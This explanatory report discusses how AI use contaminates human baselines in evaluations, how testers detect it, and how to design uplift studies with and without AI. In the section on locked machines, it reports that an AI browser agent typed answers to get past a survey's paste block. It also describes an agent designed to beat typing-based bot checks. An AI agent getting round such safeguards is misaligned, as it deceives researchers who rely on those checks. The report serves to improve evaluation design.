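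| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* | Prolific | 9% | 3.6 |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk | 33–46% | 13–18 |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | 83.7% | 33.5 |

These errors are calculated on the assumption that anyone who gets help copies every answer, but many people don't. In the chat histories, 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. People who copy some answers may also be careless on the questions they answer themselves. Xu and Malkin included a reading question that every chatbot they tried got right. Only 67% of suspected AI users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants.

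A baseline that uses the best person's score is much more vulnerable to undisclosed AI use than one that uses the average score. If each of 12 participants independently has a 9% chance of copying from an AI, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.91¹², or 68%, and one such person could set the "best human" score.

Testers can try to correct the average afterwards, but they need a good estimate of *q*. In the first example, where 30% of participants copied, the correction gives the true 50% if testers use the right *q*, 55% if they assume 20% copied, and 43% if they assume 40% did. Removing the copiers can still leave the baseline too high, because weaker participants may be more tempted to copy. If the copiers would have scored 43% by themselves and the others scored 53%, removing the copiers gives a baseline of 53% instead of 50%.

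### Supervision and screen recording

Asking people not to use AI is the simplest precaution, but it does little by itself. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups in a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no precautions and 24.0% when the instructions directly asked workers not to use it. It fell to about 16% when the researchers also disabled pasting or showed the text as an image.

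Supervised sessions are the strongest safeguard. A supervisor in the room can see a phone or a second laptop, and meeting participants in person rules out automated programs posing as people. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, also recommend live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, though they warn that these need far more staff. Video is less secure, since a second screen can sit just outside the camera's view. Supervision also makes the test somewhat less realistic, because people may work differently when someone is watching, and professionals who have to travel to a test centre don't have their own desk and reference books. Supervision suits a 90-minute session of puzzle games much better than a task that takes a week.

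Screen recording is more practical for long tasks, because people can work at home with familiar software. It shows chatbot windows, AI answers in search results and code that appears in the editor all at once. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* lists the use of forbidden AI tools among METR's reasons for excluding attempts. But a recording doesn't show a phone beside the keyboard, and someone has to review it to detect any AI use.

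Recording also has to be compulsory. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) offered participants a $5 bonus for a screen recording, and only eleven sent one. Volunteers are presumably the people least likely to have cheated. Requiring recordings will put off some honest people too, especially professionals with confidential work on their computers, so testers should report how many refused.

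### Locked machines and late release

A locked machine or web page stops people from opening other programs or pasting text. To keep a group of story writers unaided, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) made participants work in full-screen mode, warned them whenever they left it, and blocked outside text. These safeguards removed 29 workers from one study and 35 from another, but someone could still have copied a story by hand from another device, pausing now and then to look natural. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) went further and ended the session after three attempts to take a screenshot.

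Locks on a survey page, such as disabled pasting, can make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on MTurk, 29% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to a question that needed an explanation, and 14% of responses had no keystroke data, probably because those participants had tampered with the page's code. Blocking paste also removes one of the best signs of copying, and it doesn't stop every AI agent. In tests in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude browser agent typed its answers instead of pasting them and completed the locked survey in 6 of 10 runs when asked simply to fill it out.

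Of all the safeguards, locks make professional work the least realistic. A programmer loses a familiar editor along with its AI features, and may have come to depend on both. *cyborg evals*, a post on LessWrong, describes a hypothetical task that took engineers 8 hours in 2024 and would now take them 20 without AI. A lock would keep AI out of that baseline, but the longer time would reflect lost practice as well as the difficulty of the task.

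Testers can also keep the tasks secret until the session starts. This prevents people from preparing answers with a chatbot beforehand or getting them from earlier participants, but it doesn't prevent AI use during the session. It works best for tasks that people can finish in one sitting. PaperBench's four-week schedule, by contrast, gave participants plenty of unsupervised time with the material. Secrecy is also unrealistic for work that people normally prepare for, such as a court hearing or a sales meeting.

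### Pay and questions afterwards

Participants who copy from AI rarely lose pay. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified, including all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly banned AI. A fixed fee per task encourages copying because people who copy can finish sooner for the same pay. Bonuses for high scores or speed, like METR's, encourage it even more.

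Hourly pay removes the financial incentive to finish early by using AI, and a flat rate removes the incentive to use it for a higher score. Neither deters people who copy from it because the work is boring, and both give participants less reason to try hard, which could make the baseline too low. A reasonable compromise is to keep the performance bonus but pay it only after someone has checked the recording of the session.

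Asking participants afterwards whether they used AI catches a minority of those who did. Of the 31 workers flagged by the most reliable signs in the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, 11 admitted using it. People seem to under-report even when nobody can identify their answers. Sehgal and colleagues used a method that hid individual answers to survey 2,500 Prolific workers, and estimated that 14% had ever used AI on a study. About 63% used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of weekly users had used it on a study, as the chat histories suggest, the true share would be at least 43%.

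Asking baseliners how they reached an answer is more revealing. A baseliner who can't explain a key step in their solution probably didn't write it. These questions don't interfere with the work, but they miss people who read the chatbot's reasoning carefully, and they can be unfair to experts who work by intuition. A confident account doesn't prove that someone worked unaided. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, Singh, Garofalo and colleagues (2025) set out to interview people about mental health chatbots and found participants using AI to deceive the researchers.

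### Statistical checks and AI-text detectors

Statistical checks look for signs of AI use in the data and barely change working conditions. The most useful sign is how people type. Zhang and colleagues' typing check flagged every commercial agent that ran without human help and none of the people they tested in person. It was less reliable when a person assisted the agent, and it missed an agent whose designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, so using it would lose money on a survey that pays $1 but make money on a professional baseline that pays $100.

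Unusually fast completion is an unreliable sign of AI use. In the drone survey, suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, although this difference could be due to chance. Unusually high scores are a worse reason to exclude people, because removing people for scoring too well necessarily lowers the baseline.

AI-text detectors estimate from the text alone whether a chatbot wrote it. They are weak evidence, partly because they need a passage of text. About half of the assisted submissions in the chat histories involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or exact answers, which Prolific's detector does not screen. For such answers, testers could run popular chatbots on the same questions and look for participants who made the same unusual mistakes. This will become less useful as chatbots make fewer mistakes.

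General detectors also miss much AI-written text. In 2023, GPTZero detected only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Their own classifier was at least 97% accurate, but they had trained it on summaries that people wrote for the same task before ChatGPT existed. A new benchmark has no such human-written answers to train on, and a classifier trained on one chatbot's style may not detect text from a newer one.

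When few participants cheat, a detector with a low false alarm rate can still flag more honest people than cheaters. Suppose chatbots wrote 50 of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 60% of those but also flags 5% of the human answers. It would flag 30 AI answers and about 48 human ones. If the detector misclassifies polished writing as AI-written, removing everyone it flags would also remove some of the best participants. Testers should use a flag only as a reason to look at the recording or ask the participant questions.

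Prolific offers researchers double their money back for submissions by AI agents, but only if its own bot check flags them (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). The guarantee doesn't cover real people who paste from a chatbot.

### Why old web-access figures cannot be repeated

When non-experts scored 34% on GPQA, web access only let them search and read. If researchers repeated the test today with similar people and the same rule, many would see an AI-written answer at the top of the first page of search results. A higher score could mean that the new participants were better, that they had used the AI-written answers, or that the questions and answers had spread online since the original test.

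Researchers who want a figure comparable with older baselines have to recreate the conditions of the time. They could turn off AI answers in the search engine, block chatbot sites and record every search, or limit people to a saved collection of older web pages. Only the saved collection excludes ordinary pages written by AI, but it also excludes everything new, so it suits science questions better than questions about current affairs.

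Some researchers no longer try to separate web search from AI use. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports what it calls a human baseline from 420 people, who could use the internet or AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI. This may reflect how people now look things up, but the baseline is AI-assisted, so its scores can't be compared directly with GPQA's 34%, which came from people searching the web.

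## Deciding whether people should be tested with or without AI

Even when testers keep AI out of a baseline, the result may not reflect how people work. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Timing that researcher without AI would measure a way of working that is probably now rare at the company.

Evaluators can test people without AI, with the AI they normally use, or both ways. This choice can determine whether AI appears to be improving.

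### The case for a fixed yardstick

Testing people without AI puts models from different years on one scale. Lee's list of METR's time horizons starts at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is at least 600 times as long, even at the low end of its wide confidence interval. If METR's baseliners had used the best model available each year, an hour on the scale would have meant something different in 2026 than in 2023.

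Testing people without AI also keeps the human baseline independent of the model being evaluated. If people use that model, their scores partly reflect its ability, and a person who accepts all its answers will get the same score as the model.

Safety thresholds especially need a fixed standard. An AI-assisted baseline rises with each new model, so models could become far more capable without appearing far ahead of people. Wider access to AI help does not make instructions for building a weapon any less dangerous.

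This approach requires testers to time more people whenever they add longer tasks, but most of the programmers they can hire now rely on AI. Those who never adopted it are a small and unusual group. Competitive programmers still practise without AI, but many are students, and contest problems have little in common with a professional task that takes 8 to 30 hours.

To correct for lost practice, testers could give today's baseliners some tasks that people already completed in 2024. If today's group takes 1.5 times as long, testers could divide its times on new tasks by 1.5. This would work only if the two groups were otherwise equally skilled and lost practice slowed people by the same proportion on old and new tasks.

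### The case for testing people as they now work

An employer considering replacing an accountant with a model needs to know how well the accountant performs with AI. Suppose the accountant scores 40% alone, the model scores 70%, and the two together score 85%. The model outscores the unaided accountant by 30 points, but a firm that uses both would fall from 85% to 70% if it dismissed the accountant.

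Supporters of this approach have proposed "cyborg evals", in which people using the current generation of AI compete with people using the next one. Recruitment is easier because nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This measures the benefit of the newer model over the older one, but not the benefit of either over working without AI.

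The history of chess supports testing people and AI together. In 1997, the best computers and the best people were about equal. Computers were stronger by 2005, but for the next two years a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Accounts differ on whether people added anything between 2010 and 2017. They have added nothing since DeepMind introduced its program AlphaZero in 2017. Testing people only without AI would have missed that they remained useful for at least two years after 2005, and perhaps twelve. People may stay useful for longer in jobs that, unlike chess, require someone to decide what the goal is.

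Once people add nothing, an AI-assisted baseline measures only the AI, as it would have done in Mercor's accounting study.

Some critics object that contests between solo AI and solo people encourage developers to make models that replace workers, because developers build whatever benchmarks reward. Tests of people and AI together would instead reward models that ask useful questions and make their mistakes easy to spot. There is some evidence that making a model more accurate by itself can make a team perform worse if people find its errors harder to predict.

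The argument about incentives is plausible, but companies also build autonomous agents because customers pay for them, and a new benchmark wouldn't change that. The critics accept that some systems, such as driverless cars, need to be tested without a person. They also point out that tests of whether AI could help someone make a weapon already measure a person and a model together.

### How the choice can hide progress

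Suppose that in year one, a model can handle tasks that take people 10 hours without AI and 4 hours with it. In year two, a new model can handle tasks that take people 20 hours without AI. AI assistants have also improved, so people using them finish these longer tasks in 4 hours too. The time horizon has doubled when measured in unaided hours but hasn't changed when measured in assisted hours.

The general relationship is simple. If *H* is the horizon in unaided hours and *s* is how many times faster people work with AI, the horizon in assisted hours is:

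*A* = *H*/*s*

In the example, *H* rises from 10 to 20 and *s* from 2.5 to 5, so *A* stays at 4 hours. If *s* had risen only to 3, *A* would have grown to 6.7 hours. If *s* had risen to 8, *A* would have fallen to 2.5 hours, making a much better model look worse.

Both measures are correct. The unaided one shows what the model can do by itself, and the assisted one shows how many hours of work by an employer's current staff the model could take over at a time. The assisted figure hasn't grown because the staff now do twice as much work in 4 hours as they did a year earlier.

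Reporting human scores with and without AI lets readers see whether the model, the people or both have changed, and gives the uplift, *s*. The main objection is cost, because testing both conditions takes roughly twice as many people and long tasks are already expensive. Testers could save money by measuring both conditions on a sample of the tasks and only one on the rest. But even a sample requires people willing to work without AI, who are becoming hard to find.

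### Developers who won't work without AI

METR ran into this problem while repeating its own experiment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the original trial, which studied 16 developers on 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take with and without AI (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*). METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

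The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They knew which tasks allowed AI, but that doesn't easily explain the slowdown, because people who expect a tool to help would probably try at least as hard when using it.

The second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new developers. Both confidence intervals included zero.

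The true benefit was probably larger, because developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks in the no-AI condition. Another said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

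A few missing tasks can change the result considerably. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

METR believes that most developers and tasks were unaffected, which limits the error, but the missing developers probably included the heaviest AI users. The cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have kept some developers away. Higher pay would probably persuade more people to work without AI, and METR is considering it along with shorter, more intensive experiments. Assigning everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding any back, but it wouldn't persuade those who refuse to join.

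Timing tasks has also become harder. When a developer starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting, it is unclear how many hours to report for the first. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this type of trial "now unreliable".

### Productivity compared with an imagined baseline

Researchers can instead ask people how much they would get done without AI. METR did this during an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, which it describes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. Yet by the company's index of benchmark scores, its models were improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (confidence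 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Both figures could be right. Suppose researchers spend half of a project waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the rest of their work 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

METR nevertheless considered the 12-fold estimate very weak evidence, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Staff had answered informal Slack polls without much thought. They also had to imagine working without AI, which some hadn't done for a long time. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who hadn't personally written any code for about five months. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to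 ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, which would mean they worked 1.25 times as fast, but their real speed was about 0.84 times normal. They therefore overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true figure would be 8 rather than 12. Their error could easily be larger, because METR's developers had also worked without AI on similar tasks during the trial, which gave them a basis for comparison.

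People may also save time on work that isn't worth much. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year and asked separately about the speed and value of their work with AI. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. A researcher might, for instance, use AI to build an interactive dashboard in a fraction of the usual time when the project hardly needs one. Nobody would have built it without AI, so the hours saved overstate the benefit.

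Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents estimated a gain of tenfold or more at least twice. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers' estimates in the first trial had been.

Asking people what they would give up may produce more careful answers. Researchers at OpenAI said they would trade a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, so agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. If agents multiplied output by 12, the team could give up 92% of its headcount and still produce as much. This is only a rough check, because it concerns a different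 company and people may be reluctant to lose colleagues for other reasons.

Instead of self-reports, Kwa (2026) used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors added each day, which by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its level in 2021–2024. Kwa applied standard economic models to that increase and estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. These estimates measure different things, but most are much closer to 2 than to 12.

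### Whether people lose the skill

Developers who refuse to work without AI may just dislike working that way. If they have also become worse at working unaided, the human baseline without AI will fall over time, and a model could overtake it without improving.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Some hospitals use AI software that points out suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found only one study that directly measured how doctors performed without AI after using it routinely. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the software arrived and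 in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

A drop of that size could reverse a comparison with AI. If an AI system working alone had found adenomas in 25% of similar patients, its detection rate would have been lower than the doctors' before they began using the software and higher a few months later.

However, the study was observational, so something other than lost skill may have caused the drop. For example, the doctors may have used the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving lower-risk patients for the unaided examinations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out seasonal changes or a trend that had already begun. The confidence interval for the drop was also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

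Later work has not settled the matter. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* says there is little evidence on whether the software improves or erodes doctors' skills over time. It also notes that randomised trials had suggested the software helps doctors find more growths, but recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned this.

It is unclear whether programmers lose their skills in the same way. Ten developers took part in both of METR's trials, but they brought different tasks each time, so their unaided times are not directly comparable. Testers could learn more by letting people practise without AI for a few days before timing them. If they quickly regained their speed, they were probably just out of practice.

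### Matching the baseline to the claim

To support a claim that a model can replace a worker, evaluators need a baseline from people doing the job as they do it now, including with any AI they use. The employer's own standard is a useful check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, though two led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

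When a study tests whether AI helps novices, the comparison group should have whatever novices would otherwise use. A developer deciding whether to release a model should therefore let that group use AI models that are already public. A researcher measuring how much AI adds in total should give the group no AI.

A claim that a model exceeds expert ability needs unaided experts, because otherwise their scores would include the ability of whatever AI they used.

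To show that AI speeds up a firm, researchers need to measure the firm's progress before and after a change in its use of AI. METR's comparison of Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025 showed a 1.9-fold acceleration. Staff already had AI tools in the earlier period, so this figure does not measure everything AI contributes. METR also warned that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the acceleration look too large.

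| Claim | Human baseline | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The model can replace a worker | People in that job, with the AI and other tools they normally use | The model alone, including the time others spend checking its work |
| The model helps a novice | Novices with only the tools they would otherwise have | Similar novices who also have the model, with random assignment |
| The model exceeds expert ability | Unaided experts in the field, still in practice | The model alone on the same tasks |
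| AI speeds up a firm | The firm's own earlier progress, with its AI use at that time stated | The firm's progress after its AI use changed, allowing for changes in staff and computing power |

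## Building a baseline from people who use AI

An AI-assisted baseline needs a fuller description than an unaided one, because the score depends on the person, the model and how they work together. Working without AI means much the same thing in every study, but a participant working with AI may have a free chatbot and no instructions, or may run a set of coding agents after using them every day for a year.

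Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI help in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks, knowing the goal of each but not the method. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use AI.

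### The procedure

The evaluator first fixes the AI model, its version and its tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. Hong and colleagues fixed only the companies, letting participants use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. These included GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Real novices would have switched to the new models too, so this was a sensible way to find out what a novice could do that summer, but the result can't be attributed to any particular model. The trial also used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so it measured how much help the models could give rather than how much the public would get.

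Evaluators should then train participants before telling them which group they are in. All 153 participants took a four-hour course on using language models, which covered prompting, image tools and ways to catch invented facts but included no examples from the study. If only the AI group had taken the course, the trial would have measured the combined effect of the course and the AI. Evaluators should also record what participants knew beforehand. In its survey of technical workers, METR asked separately about experience with programming, AI programming tools and AI agents. This separation is useful because an experienced programmer may never have used an agent.

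The evaluator then assigns people to conditions at random. If participants chose for themselves, keen AI users would end up in the AI group, and their skill would look like an effect of the model. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician assigned participants using a public source of random numbers, so the staff could not influence who went into which group.

Small studies can get more information from each participant by having them work both with and without AI. Half the participants do task A with AI and task B without it, and the other half do the reverse, so a very good engineer raises both averages. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on LessWrong, recommends this design in a plan to test each new model on 50 tasks that take about an hour with AI. It puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in valuable fields. The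 plan is cheap because it estimates how long the tasks would take without AI, for example 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter, but any error in those estimates causes an error in the calculated uplift.

Human time and computing both need limits. Hong and colleagues gave every participant 39 four-hour sessions and banned studying at home. These limits would not be enough with today's agents, because a participant could start an agent at the end of a session and collect the result the next morning. The evaluator also has to cap either spending on computing or the hours an agent may run unattended, and report how much participants used. A different time limit can reverse a comparison, as RE-Bench showed for AI working alone.

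A log of every exchange with the AI shows what help people actually got. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Forty per cent never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in a dish of cells. Logs miss what happens away from the screen. An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also recorded how participants handled the equipment and dealt with one another. Hong and colleagues put the two groups in separate rooms, which made it harder for participants with AI to pass on its advice to those without it.

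Finally, the people who score the work shouldn't know who had AI. Two couriers who had no part in the scoring collected the laboratory samples under code names and mixed the groups together. Blinding is harder with written work, because markers may recognise a chatbot's style. Scorers also need to judge quality even when the main outcome is time. Some developers in METR's second productivity trial said their code quality, documentation or number of tests differed depending on whether they could use AI, so the hours with and without AI weren't always for equivalent work.

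Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to count participants who drop out. In the laboratory trial, 25 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. On one of the five tasks, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Counting everyone is safer, because AI may affect who gives up.

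### Why two arms are not enough

Suppose people working alone score 50 on a test and people with AI score 80, an uplift of 30 points. If the AI alone scores 78, people add only 2 points to its score, and most of the uplift is the model's own work rather than a result of collaboration.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend three arms as a minimum: people alone with their ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. They define two ratios:

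*U* = (person with AI) / (person alone)

*S* = (person with AI) / (the better of person alone and AI alone)

Here *U* is 80/50, or 1.6, and *S* is 80/78, or about 1.03. *U* measures uplift as a multiple, and *S* exceeds 1 only when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

An employer choosing between a person with AI and AI alone needs *S*, but *U* matters more to someone worried about misuse. A novice who can make something dangerous by copying out a model's instructions is a threat even if they add nothing to them. Vaccaro and colleagues wrote their framework for this kind of danger. They still want the AI-alone arm, because it shows whether the danger depends on a person's judgement and persistence or whether the model supplies nearly everything needed.

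The person's contribution is much harder to measure than the uplift. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, ten people in each arm are enough to show that a 30-point uplift isn't chance, since the confidence interval extends about 19 points either way. Estimating the person's 2-point contribution to within 2 points would take nearly 400 people with AI, even if the model had been run enough times to make its own score almost certain. Many studies large enough to show uplift will therefore be too small to show whether the person raised or lowered the model's score.

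The AI-alone arm also needs a fair set-up. People who work with a model can reject a bad answer and ask again, so a model working alone with one attempt and a short prompt will look weaker than it is. The evaluator should give it the same tools and amount of compute, and a carefully written prompt.

Ratios are unreliable when few people succeed unaided. If nobody does, *U* is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the AI has made a new ability possible. That is reasonable if the person-alone arm was large. With only ten people, a true success rate of 10% would still produce no successes about a third of the time, so the infinite ratio could easily be due to chance.

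### Counting the hours

Agents make it unclear how long a task took. Suppose a programmer has three tasks that would each take 8 hours without AI. With an agent, each takes an hour to set up, three hours to run and an hour to check. The programmer sets up all three in turn, waits an hour, and then checks them in turn, finishing all three in 7 hours.

| What the evaluator counts | Hours with AI | Speed-up over 24 hours |
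|---|---|---|
| Active human time | 6 | 4.0 |
| Start to finish for the batch | 7 | 3.4 |
| Start to finish for each task, added up | 15 | 1.6 |

Active human time is the right measure of labour cost if the person can do something useful while waiting. Start-to-finish time matters to anyone with a deadline. The sum of the separate task times is misleading here because it counts the same hour two or three times, but a developer who notes when each task begins and ends will produce that sum. An evaluator can avoid this by recording which task the person is attending to at each moment. None of the three measures includes the nine hours of agent time, which the employer also pays for.

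The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 refers to active human time, about 4.4 hours instead of eight. If each model had also run unattended for four hours, the elapsed time would be about 8.4 hours instead of 12, a 1.4-fold speed-up.

The task was fixed, so participants could not hold work back the way developers had in METR's second productivity trial. In February, METR had also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more of the developers who dislike working without AI.

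A speed-up measured this way can depend on the endpoint chosen. Optimisation usually brings large gains early and small ones later. Suppose the Opus group had cut the script's running time by 50% after six hours and by 52% after eight, while the Fable group had made the same cuts after 4 and 4.4 hours. The speed-up would be 1.8 at the eight-hour mark but only 1.5 at the six-hour mark, although the people and models are the same. Publishing the whole curve for each group would let readers see how much the choice of endpoint matters.

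The pilot's main limitation is its single task. Making a script faster suits AI unusually well, because the model can run the script and see at once whether a change helped. There is no reason to expect 1.8 on a task that needs taste or negotiation. The 1.8 also doesn't show how far Fable 5 would have got by itself. METR published the work as a research note, which gets less review than its papers.

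### A null result with 153 novices

The main outcome of the laboratory trial was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This null result doesn't show that the AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If just two fewer people in the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79, and the AI would have appeared to help.

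The trial is more informative about large effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that safety studies decide beforehand on the smallest uplift that would be worrying, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Given the internet group's success rate, a fivefold increase would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of four. The trial was large enough to detect an increase of that size, and its interval excludes one. The interval doesn't exclude an increase from 6.6% to 17%, and whether that would be alarming depends on the danger involved rather than the statistics.

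Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which put the success rate with AI at about 1.4 times the rate without it on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. When they split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who fails an early step never reaches the later ones.

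Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether AI helped. Between the second week and the last, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so models that beat experts on written biology questions were apparently less useful to beginners than videos of someone doing the task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong, or did not know what to ask it. A third arm, in which experts judged plans that a model wrote by itself, could have helped to separate these explanations without requiring the model to handle laboratory equipment. If those plans were sound, the problem would have been in carrying them out.

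In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes that the result surprised most experts and professional forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The experts and forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Righetti also values the measured success rate without AI, because specialists had disagreed about what novices could do. That figure will still be useful when the models in the trial are obsolete, but only five of 76 people succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.

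### When a person and an AI beat both alone

A person can improve on a model's score only by being right where the model is wrong, and only if the team recognizes the right answer. In the example where people score 50, the AI scores 78 and the team scores 80, the AI misses 22 questions in 100. If people's successes are unrelated to the AI's, they would answer about half of those 22 correctly, so a team that always picked the right member's answer would score about 89, 11 points more than the AI alone. The actual team gains 2 of those 11 points.

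The study *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* measured both quantities on questions about general knowledge, long documents, science and deception. Its 420 participants answered individually, and the majority answer of three people was right 49.9% of the time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% when its most common answer from 20 attempts was used. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either side had it would have raised the score to about 78%. The researchers' software chose between the human and AI answers based on each side's confidence, and it scored 69.3%. It captured less than a twentieth of the possible gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

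The researchers then showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least sure. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% that the model scored alone. On the 122 test questions, that lead amounts to less than one question. Almost all the improvement came where the AI's suggestions were right, so people were mostly accepting good answers rather than catching bad ones. Their accuracy rose 17.4 points on those questions, while the 5.3-point gain where the AI was wrong could have been due to chance.

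For some material, it worked better to split each question into smaller parts and ask people only about the parts where the model was unsure. This raised human accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on fact-finding, but every answer was wrong on the three sets that asked whether somebody was being deceptive. The smaller parts covered what a conversation was about, and apparently nobody was checking whether a speaker was lying.

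These results are probably more informative about the method than about the size of the gains today, because GPT-5-mini was never a leading model. But a figure like the 8.9% is useful because an evaluator can calculate it from the person-alone and AI-alone arms before paying for the third. If people are almost never right where the AI is wrong, combining the two can add little accuracy.

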